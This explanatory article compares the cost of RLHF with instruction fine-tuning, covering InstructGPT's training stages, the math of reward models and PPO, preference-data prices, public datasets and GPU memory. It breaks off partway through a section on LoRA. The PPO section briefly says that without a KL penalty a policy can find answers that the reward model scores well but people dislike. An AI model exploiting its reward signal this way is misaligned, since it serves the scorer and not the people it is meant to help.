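# The cost of RLHF and why open-source developers rely on instruction fine-tuning

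## The training stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Developers collect the choices, fit a second model that predicts them, and adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI applied RLHF to its GPT-3 model to make InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made the method famous. Instruction fine-tuning is a simpler method that trains the language model on example instructions and answers, making it more likely to write similar answers. RLHF pipelines normally begin with instruction fine-tuning, so large laboratories do both. Small groups that build on freely downloadable models have often stopped after instruction fine-tuning, as Stanford did in 2023 with Alpaca, which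 cost under $600 to make.

The usual explanation for why open-source developers rely on instruction fine-tuning is that RLHF costs too much. InstructGPT is a good test of this because OpenAI published its training recipe, data counts and most of its compute figures.

### Why a pretrained model continues text

A pretrained model (or base model) is trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. It generates text by repeating this prediction. The training task doesn't distinguish requests from other text. Questions on the web often appear in lists, so a base model may well continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in GPT-3, which could respond to a request to explain the moon landing to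 a six-year-old with more phrases of the same sort.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes a clear example of a pretrained model failing to follow an instruction. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments instead of a story.

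GPT-3 often has the ability to follow an instruction even when it fails to do so. Another prompt asks what a list does in a piece of code. In the printed sample, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options instead of an answer, but it does answer the question about half the time. Putting worked examples in the prompt (a "few-shot" prompt) also helps. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the later training as a way to "unlock" capabilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, a fairly small amount of further training could change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes a cheap substitute for RLHF plausible.

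### Demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. Their first job was to write demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a good answer. The contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, because OpenAI's customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 and the project needed some to start from.

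Instruction fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model to reproduce the answers. Following Raschka, one can write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, for an answer of $n$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the instruction, $y_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the token that appears in the demonstration. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

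This is the pretraining loss, except that only answer tokens count. The change matters for data like InstructGPT's, where the contractors' prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers only 38. A loss over all the tokens would mostly train the model to write prompts. Leaving prompt tokens out of the loss doesn't reduce the computation, as Raschka points out, because the model must still process the whole prompt to predict the answer.

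Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, but people's ratings of the model kept improving. The loss is therefore a rather loose guide to what people like, which is one reason to measure their preferences directly.

### The reward model

A demonstration shows the model one good answer but not how other answers compare with it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that instruction fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, while RLHF adjusts it based on whole responses and also gives it examples of what to avoid.

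In the second stage, OpenAI's contractors ranked the models' answers. The training set had 33,207 prompts, four fifths of them from customers, and a contractor ranked four to nine answers to each. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. To fit that number to the rankings, one needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

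$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's own parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}$. Training should make the choices that people really made as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, gets from there to the loss in two moves, taking the logarithm and flipping the sign. InstructGPT's version also averages over the pairs from each prompt:

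$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of human comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

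In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The researchers split them into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The last training stage therefore relies on a reward model that, on average, wrongly predicts a given contractor's choice on more than a quarter of pairs.

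OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, including the largest at 175 billion. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable, and using one would have required far more compute in the next stage.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the third stage, the language model becomes a "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a system that chooses actions, which here are complete answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with new answers. PPO also needs a value model, which predicts the reward still to come and helps assign credit to individual tokens. OpenAI initialized its value model as a copy of the reward model.

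This stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no new human labels. The policy went through 256,000 rounds of answering and scoring, or about eight answers per prompt. The quantity that training pushes up is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

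The policy $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO began. The first average is over prompts and the policy's own answers to them ($D_{\pi_\phi}$). It includes the reward and a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, that grows as the policy makes an answer more probable than the reference model did. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

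The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Without it, PPO can find answers that score well but that people dislike. If the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 1.65 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is about 50. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the penalty is one point of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the better of two answers one point apart 73% of the time. The drift is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by at least one point. When Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 and to 2, people rated both models poorly.

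The last term, with strength $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, well. OpenAI added it after seeing PPO damage other abilities. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 175B model's score without examples in the prompt fell from 64.3 for GPT-3 to 43.7 after PPO, but was 59.9 when pretraining text was mixed in. Adding this text doubled the training time. Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the models trained with this text.

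### What each stage added

Labellers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. People usually quote this result, but it doesn't help in choosing between RLHF and instruction fine-tuning, because GPT-3 had received neither. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

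InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% (±2 points) against OpenAI's own 175B model trained only on demonstrations, the comparison most relevant to choosing between RLHF and instruction fine-tuning. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so the result doesn't merely reflect the tastes of the 40 contractors who did.

The margin is large, but it may not all be due to reinforcement learning. The baseline was trained on about 13,000 prompts, of which only 1,430 came from customers. The RLHF model also used another 33,000 ranked prompts and 31,000 practice prompts, nearly all from customers, and the test used customers' prompts too. A baseline trained on more demonstrations, with the same labelling budget as the RLHF model, might have closed some of the gap, but OpenAI didn't test one.

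Results on automatic tests are more mixed. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions and measures the share of answers that are both true and informative. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the 175B models scored 25% (GPT-3), 27% (demonstrations only) and 69% (InstructGPT), so nearly all of the gain came from RLHF rather than instruction fine-tuning. When the prompt also told the models to decline unless certain, the gap shrank to 21% against 32%. On DROP, which tests reasoning over paragraphs, the demonstration-only model scored slightly higher than InstructGPT when the prompt included examples, at 35.9 against 33.3. A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones. When told to complete sentences in a biased and offensive way, InstructGPT produced clearly more toxic text than either GPT-3 or the demonstration-only model.

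In instruction fine-tuning, the relevance of the demonstrations can matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively, against the baseline, which was fine-tuned on about 13,000 purpose-made demonstrations. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in such collections, made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

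### A small share of OpenAI's bill and the whole of a small group's

Researchers often measure training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second sustained for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Petaflop/s-days (175B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | none | ordinary text | 3,640 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 12,725 | a written answer to each prompt | 4.9 |
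| Reward model (6B) | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | no separate figure |
| PPO with pretraining mix | 31,144 | the prompts only | 60 |

Based on these figures, Ouyang and colleagues called the cost of alignment "modest relative to pretraining". The figures support this, since PPO used 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining and instruction fine-tuning used 0.13%. Ouyang and colleagues add that collecting the data was also cheap relative to pretraining, but they don't say how much it cost. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, correctly notes that the three compute figures leave out the human labels.

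PPO used little compute compared with pretraining, which OpenAI had paid for. But a university group or a hobbyist downloads the pretrained model for free and pays only for the later stages. PPO accounts for 92% of the 64.9 petaflop/s-days that the table gives for the two later stages, so a group that stops after fine-tuning on demonstrations cuts its training compute by a factor of 13 and doesn't have to pay for rankings.

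The gap is probably wider in money than in compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, converts compute to cost by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. It assumes that a chip reaches 15 to 35% of its peak speed in supervised training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating answers. InstructGPT's instruction fine-tuning would then take roughly 340 to 790 chip-hours on the H800, the chip Epoch AI uses as its standard, and its PPO run would take 7,300 to 29,000. At €2 an hour, the rate in the technical report *EngGPT2* (2026), fine-tuning would cost about €700 to €1,600 and PPO €15,000 to €58,000. These are crude estimates for one successful run of a very large model, and they exclude labels, failed runs and salaries. A small group would train a much smaller model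 and pay less for both stages, but PPO would still cost many times more than fine-tuning.

*EngGPT2* shows how the two ways of counting can differ. Its developers used about 250,000 GPU-hours, of which only 4,000, or 1.6%, went to fine-tuning and alignment. That share is almost the same as InstructGPT's, and at the developers' own rate it comes to €8,000. Elsewhere the share has grown. Lambert describes recipes that by 2026 have many more stages than InstructGPT's and far more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the pretraining figure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 1.4 million GPU-hours for one full post-training pipeline, or 17% of the total. Most of this newer work rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct result in mathematics, so it is not RLHF in the strict sense.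 It does suggest that post-training compute was "modest relative to pretraining" in 2022 but may no longer be.

People use "open-source" loosely for models that are free to download. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) reserves the term for systems that come with their parameters, their training code, and their training data or enough information to reproduce it, all free of restrictions on use. A model is "open-weight" if its parameters can be downloaded, though its licence may limit how people use them. Fine-tuning requires the parameters but not the original training code or data, so "open-source developers" in this context are mostly people working with open-weight models.

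Open-source developers who stop at instruction fine-tuning avoid the expense of the rankings, the reward model and most of the compute. They may also lose the qualities that led labellers to pick the RLHF model's answers nearly three times in four. Lambert thinks the loss is real, and that RLHF and related methods "cannot be easily dispensed with" where performance matters. Meta evidently agreed, since it used both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF for Llama 2-Chat, a model that anyone could then download. Developers can also use less expensive methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Their choice depends on what each part of RLHF costs a group that starts from a free model, and how much of its benefit that group can get for less.

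## The cost of human preference data

A group that downloads a pretrained model for free still needs preference pairs. OpenAI hired its own contractors for InstructGPT, but developers who want new human comparisons now usually buy them from vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit labellers and manage their work. Buyers rarely describe these deals in public, but the 2026 version of Lambert's book follows a purchase from the search for a vendor to the last delivery. Lambert knows the process from the buyer's side because he commissioned human-written training data while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, though his is only one buyer's view.

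### Buying comparisons from a vendor

The buyer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Demand exceeds the number of labellers that vendors can organise, so vendors tend to prioritise customers with large budgets and well-known brands. A newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they had agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

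Suppliers' default contracts often forbid buyers from openly releasing the preference data they buy. This doesn't hurt companies that keep their data private, but open-source developers who want others to be able to reproduce their models have to negotiate an exception, and they have little leverage with a supplier that has bigger customers waiting.

The buyer and vendor then agree on long, detailed instructions for the labellers, which cover corner cases and priorities, such as how to weigh a helpful answer against a more truthful one. The buyer also chooses a scale. A five-point scale lets labellers record a tie, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work forces them to prefer one answer. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that most teams reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so they pay for some detail that they never use.

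Vendors schedule labellers weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding, so a team can't always postpone data collection.

A typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. A smaller contract costs around $500,000, more than 800 times what Stanford spent on Alpaca. In the first weeks, the team trains on each batch, looks at what changed, and asks the vendor for adjustments. It expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. If a team discards a quarter of its comparisons, each one it keeps costs a third more than the contract price.

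By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. This requires a reward model, a training loop and evaluations that the team already trusts. Without them, the team can't tell whether a batch helped or what to ask the vendor to change, and new batches keep arriving. Lambert describes first-time teams that reach the last weeks still paying people to compare answers from a model they have little confidence in. A new team may therefore spend much of its first contract learning how to use the data well.

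Managing all this takes staff. In "Llama 2", a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert guessed that one to three people could release a good instruction-tuned model, but that the kind of RLHF Meta had just described would need at least six to ten, partly because it involves contracts and working closely with vendors. He expected the number to fall over time.

### Why comparisons go stale

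Preference pairs also lose value as the model improves. Reinforcement learning researchers call data "on-policy" when it comes from the current policy. Lambert uses the term more loosely for preference pairs, to mean that the answers come from the current model or a closely related one.

On-policy data matters because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training comparisons, while PPO may push the policy towards answers that look quite different. Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's answers have some feature, such as a closing summary. If labellers compare $N$ pairs of independently sampled answers, the expected number of pairs in which only one answer has the feature is

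$$N_{\text{differ}} = 2p(1-p)N$$

With 50,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, only 990 pairs give direct evidence about whether people like closing summaries. If PPO then trains the policy to write them half the time, a new set of 50,000 comparisons would contain 25,000 such pairs. The old set therefore has the least evidence about the new habits that most need checking. If the policy learned to write summaries because the reward model scored them too highly, more training against the same reward model will reinforce the mistake.

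Preference data becomes less useful as the model changes, so Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2-Chat every week, from successive versions of the model. For the same reason, a group that buys preference data for this year's model will need to buy more for next year's.

It is uncertain how much less useful off-policy data is. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", and the main experiment he cites is indirect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, ran PPO with 17 different reward models on an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reasonably accurate reward models raised this to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved with similar data. But reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant, did much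 worse and often failed to improve the model at all, even when they scored near the top on the paper's own benchmark. Tülu 3 and Meta's assistant were trained from the same pretrained model, so even a fairly closely related model was a poor starting point for a reward model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

These results show that a reward model has to suit the policy, so a group can't simply download the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's starting point and its prompts, but they didn't test whether it matters how old the answers in the comparisons are or whether they came from the policy.

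Other evidence suggests that off-policy comparisons can work well. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public NVIDIA dataset whose answers came from 17 models popular in August 2024, none of them a Llama model. They trained a reward model on the dataset's English comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

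The two findings are compatible, because NVIDIA's reward model started from the same Llama model that it was later used to train. Perhaps a shared starting point matters more than labels on the policy's own answers. But neither experiment compared old labels with an equal number of fresh ones, so fresh labels might have raised the score further.

Demonstrations largely avoid this problem. Developers apply them directly to a pretrained model, which has no earlier assistant training for the data to match, and the training doesn't compare them with the model's own answers. A good answer to a question about tax law is good whichever model is trained on it, whereas a preference label records only that one answer beat another, and both may be bad. One group can therefore write a set of demonstrations that many others reuse on new models for years. This spreads the cost, while developers who need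 new comparisons every week must keep paying for them.

### Prices per comparison

Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. An AI label costs less than a cent. Published figures for human labels range from 10 cents to more than $5, and most are estimates rather than invoiced prices.

The simplest way to estimate the price of a human evaluation is to multiply the time it takes by the wage. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) estimates $0.75 per evaluation, based on a wage of $15 an hour and an earlier study in which each evaluation took about three minutes. According to the same paper, workers in Kenya labelled violent text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. At that wage, three minutes of work would cost less than 10 cents.

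*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the cost of a human comparison from the number of words the labeller reads. Comparing two short summaries of a Reddit post involved 304 words on average, and Google Cloud's labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, which gives about $0.67 per comparison. This leaves out the cost of training labellers and any premium for expertise.

The $1.30 figure in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) is the reported crowdworker cost of an Anthropic dataset, at least $60,000, divided by its number of examples. The dataset contained attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of an ordinary comparison. The highest figure, $5.64, is rougher still. In 2023, Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* put Meta's spending on preference data at about $8 million, an outsider's guess based on market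 rates. Dividing this by Meta's 1.4 million comparisons gives $5.64. The first version of the estimate was about $20 million, or $14 per comparison, but it had confused prompts with turns of conversation.

| Source of the price | Price per comparison | What it covers | Cost of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | $0.10 to $0.70 | small trained team, 10 seconds to 5 minutes each | $5,000 to $35,000 |
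| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | short summaries, priced by the word | $33,500 |
| *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* | $0.75 | three minutes at $15 an hour | $37,500 |
| *HRLAIF* (2024) | ¥6.3 (about $0.88) | three labellers for each pair | about $44,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | crowdworkers' pay only | $65,000 |
| Interconnects | $5.64 | vendor's market rate, conversations of several turns | $282,000 |

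Length explains part of the spread. The examples in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset are much longer than Reddit summaries. Labellers had to read an average of 2,638 characters of prompt and earlier conversation, then two answers averaging 1,695 characters each. That comes to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. At Google Cloud's rate, one labeller's judgement would cost about $2.20.

Comparisons cost more in conversations with several turns because the labeller must read the earlier turns. Prices for these conversations are also easy to misread, since a conversation with four turns can yield four comparisons, and the price per conversation may then be four times the price per comparison.

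Quality control can add even more to the cost than answer length, because many buyers have several people judge each pair. The price of ¥6.3 in *HRLAIF* covers three labellers, which works out at only ¥2.1, or about $0.29, each. HelpSteer3 used three to five labellers per pair, which at the estimated $2.20 per judgement comes to $6.60 to $11 per comparison, before any extra pay for expertise. A careful comparison of long answers can therefore cost ten times as much as a quick one between summaries.

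The cost of expert annotation is the hardest to estimate. HelpSteer3's vendors required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code, but the paper doesn't report the annotators' pay. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each expert-made data point. At that price, the 600 examples behind SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. The assumed price applies to problems with checkable answers, which take more work than choosing between two given answers, so it suggests how far expert prices might exceed crowd prices but shouldn't be used as a rate for preference pairs.

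Cheap preference data can also be slow to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 labellers, including some of the paper's authors, and collected 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that pace, 50,000 comparisons would take 17 to 25 weeks, and by then a developer may well have moved on to a newer model. The delay matters more to a group collecting on-policy data than to one building a general-purpose reward model, as Skywork was.

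Even at the lower estimates, preference data is expensive for a small group. The $600 that would cover Alpaca buys about 900 comparisons at $0.67 each, 460 at $1.30 or 106 at $5.64. The labels can also cost far more than training on them. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calculates that training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO costs about $0.0003 in computing per example. At that rate, training on 50,000 comparisons costs $15, while the labels cost $65,000 at $1.30 each. PPO needs much more computing than DPO, but for a small model the labels could easily still cost more than the training.

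The prices per comparison may also understate what a newcomer would pay. At the table's prices, 50,000 comparisons would cost between $5,000 and $282,000, but Lambert's example of a smaller contract is about $500,000. A group that needs only $65,000 worth of labels may struggle to interest an established vendor, and would then have to recruit, train and check labellers itself.

### What public datasets offer

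A group can avoid these costs by using comparisons that someone else has paid for and released. Anthropic published its "helpful and harmless" data (HH) in 2022 under a licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA later released HelpSteer2, whose preference set has 9,125 comparisons, and followed it in 2025 with HelpSteer3, which has 40,476. NVIDIA's licence also allows commercial use, as long as users give credit.

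HelpSteer3 would be expensive to replicate. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries took part, and each comparison needed at least three judgements, each with a short written justification. At $2.20 per judgement, the labels alone would cost roughly $270,000 to $450,000, and paying specialists would raise the total. NVIDIA also had to secure the right to release the models' answers, and signed an agreement with Mistral covering two of the 17 models.

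The datasets vary widely in age and quality. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA rate HH as poor by current standards, because its answers came from weak models and its crowdworkers had little supervision. They have an interest in favouring their own dataset, HelpSteer3, but in an outside test, Banerjee and colleagues found that training on HelpSteer3 produced better models than training on HH, even on test prompts taken from HH.

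A larger dataset isn't always much better. NVIDIA trained reward models from the same starting point on its HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, then tested them on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 77.3%, and the one trained on all of HelpSteer3 scored 78.5%, although HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many comparisons. Training on selected parts of HelpSteer3 worked better, with scores of 79.9% for the English parts and 82.4% for the multilingual part. About 9,000 careful comparisons therefore seem to provide much of the benefit, which is encouraging for small groups.

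Developers who use public preference data can't choose what the labellers judged. NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe prompts from HelpSteer3, so the dataset is of little use for teaching a model which requests to refuse. HH covers harmful requests, but only in English. HelpSteer3 includes 13 natural languages, but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, and Chinese makes up 30% of its multilingual part.

The instructions given to labellers also affect how the reward model scores responses. NVIDIA told the people judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those comparisons picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. That reward model may suit a developer who wants readable code, but it would be a poor basis for a model meant to solve hard programming problems. A developer paying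 for its own comparisons could have changed the instructions after the first batch.

Public comparisons are also off-policy for nearly everyone who uses them, and they don't update as models improve. A group can reduce the mismatch by training its own reward model on the public data, starting from its own fine-tuned model. Malik and colleagues similarly recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model rather than downloading the finished one. This requires no new labels, but the group must train and run the reward model itself.

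## The computing, memory and engineering that reinforcement learning needs

A group can download NVIDIA's comparisons for free and fit a reward model to them, but it still has to run the reinforcement learning. PPO keeps several large models in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and most of its running time goes to generating answers. The group also needs people who can notice when a run is going wrong. Since 2023, more efficient methods have greatly reduced the hardware a small group needs, but they have done less to reduce the need for experienced staff.

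### One step of PPO

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) uses PPO to train LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Training alternates between a rollout phase, which produces and scores answers, and an optimization phase, which updates the policy.

During rollout, the policy first answers a batch of 256 instructions. The reward model then scores each answer, the reference model computes the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model predicts the remaining reward at every token.

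Sun and colleagues apply the KL penalty at every token and add the reward model's score at the last one. PPO then computes an "advantage" for each token, which measures how much better the answer turned out than the value model expected. In its simplest form,

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{s=t}^{n} R_s - V_t$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $R_s$ is the reward at token $s$ after the penalty, and $V_t$ is the value model's estimate just before token $t$. If the value model expected 0.8 and the rest of the answer earned 1.5, the advantage is 0.7, and PPO makes the token more likely. Most implementations use a weighted average of short-range and long-range estimates instead, because it is less noisy.

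The optimization phase pushes up

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was generated, and "clip" limits this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common setting, and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. The limit is useful because the advantages describe the old policy's answers and become less accurate as the policy changes.

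The same phase also adjusts the value model to bring its estimates closer to the actual rewards. The policy then answers a new batch of prompts. Sun and colleagues ran about 100 of these steps.

### Memory for four models

PPO trains the policy and the value model but leaves the reward and reference models frozen. Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing its weights.

*ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual breakdown of the memory needed to train a model with Adam, a popular algorithm for updating parameters, in "mixed precision", where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. Each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for its weight, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure. A frozen model needs only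 the 2-byte weights.

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB to hold frozen. Full instruction fine-tuning needs 112 GB. PPO with four models of this size needs

$$2 \times 112 + 2 \times 14 = 252 \text{ GB}$$

The A100, a standard training GPU in 2023, has at most 80 GB of memory, so instruction fine-tuning would need at least two A100s and PPO at least four. In practice both need more, partly because training also stores intermediate results called activations. In an example from *ZeRO*, activations take 60 GB for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Discarding most of them and recomputing them later cuts this to 8 GB but increases computation by about a third.

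Generating answers also takes memory, because the model caches intermediate results for each token so far. For LLaMA 7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so 64 answers of 500 tokens each fill about 17 GB. With the software that Sun and colleagues built on, training all of LLaMA 7B's weights took four A100s for instruction fine-tuning and eight for PPO.

A smaller reward model saves a good deal of memory because the value model usually starts as a copy of it. The reference model is the same size as the policy, so the total is 18 bytes for each parameter in the policy and reward model combined. A 1-billion-parameter reward model would cut the total from 252 GB to 144 GB. OpenAI's small reward model for InstructGPT brought a similar saving.

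Developers can also split the memory load across GPUs. *ZeRO* introduced a method that reduces the 120 GB needed for a 7.5-billion-parameter model to 1.9 GB on each of 64 GPUs, but increases communication between them by about 50%. The total memory needed stays the same, so developers still have to buy or rent enough GPUs to hold it. In 2023, a machine with eight A100s cost about $200,000, and Sun and colleagues described renting one as nearly impossible. They had no access to such a machine, so they couldn't run the full version of PPO for comparison.

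### Why writing answers is slow

In instruction fine-tuning, the whole answer already exists, so a GPU can process all its tokens in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer during training, one token at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 14 GB per token. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so a 400-token answer takes at least 2.8 seconds, and the GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

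*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how idle the GPUs were when training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the models' parameters, data, code and training records. Pretraining used 41 to 43% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed. Writing answers for reinforcement learning used only 1%, even after the team had more than tripled the speed of this step.

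Generating several answers at once is more efficient because the GPU can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But every extra answer needs its own cache, so a shortage of memory also slows PPO. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured this with LLaMA 7B. When each GPU had room for one answer at a time, rollout took 17.23 seconds per answer and the update took 1.52 seconds. Freeing enough memory for four answers at a time cut rollout to 4.88 seconds per answer.

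### LoRA, QLoRA and Hydra-RLHF

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the model's weights and training small matrices added to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ is $d \times k$ and $A$ is $k \times d$. The developer chooses a small number for the rank $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In LLaMA 7B, $d$ is 4,096, so $W$ has 16.8 million entries. With $k = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, 0.4% as many as $W$, and only these need gradients and Adam's running averages.

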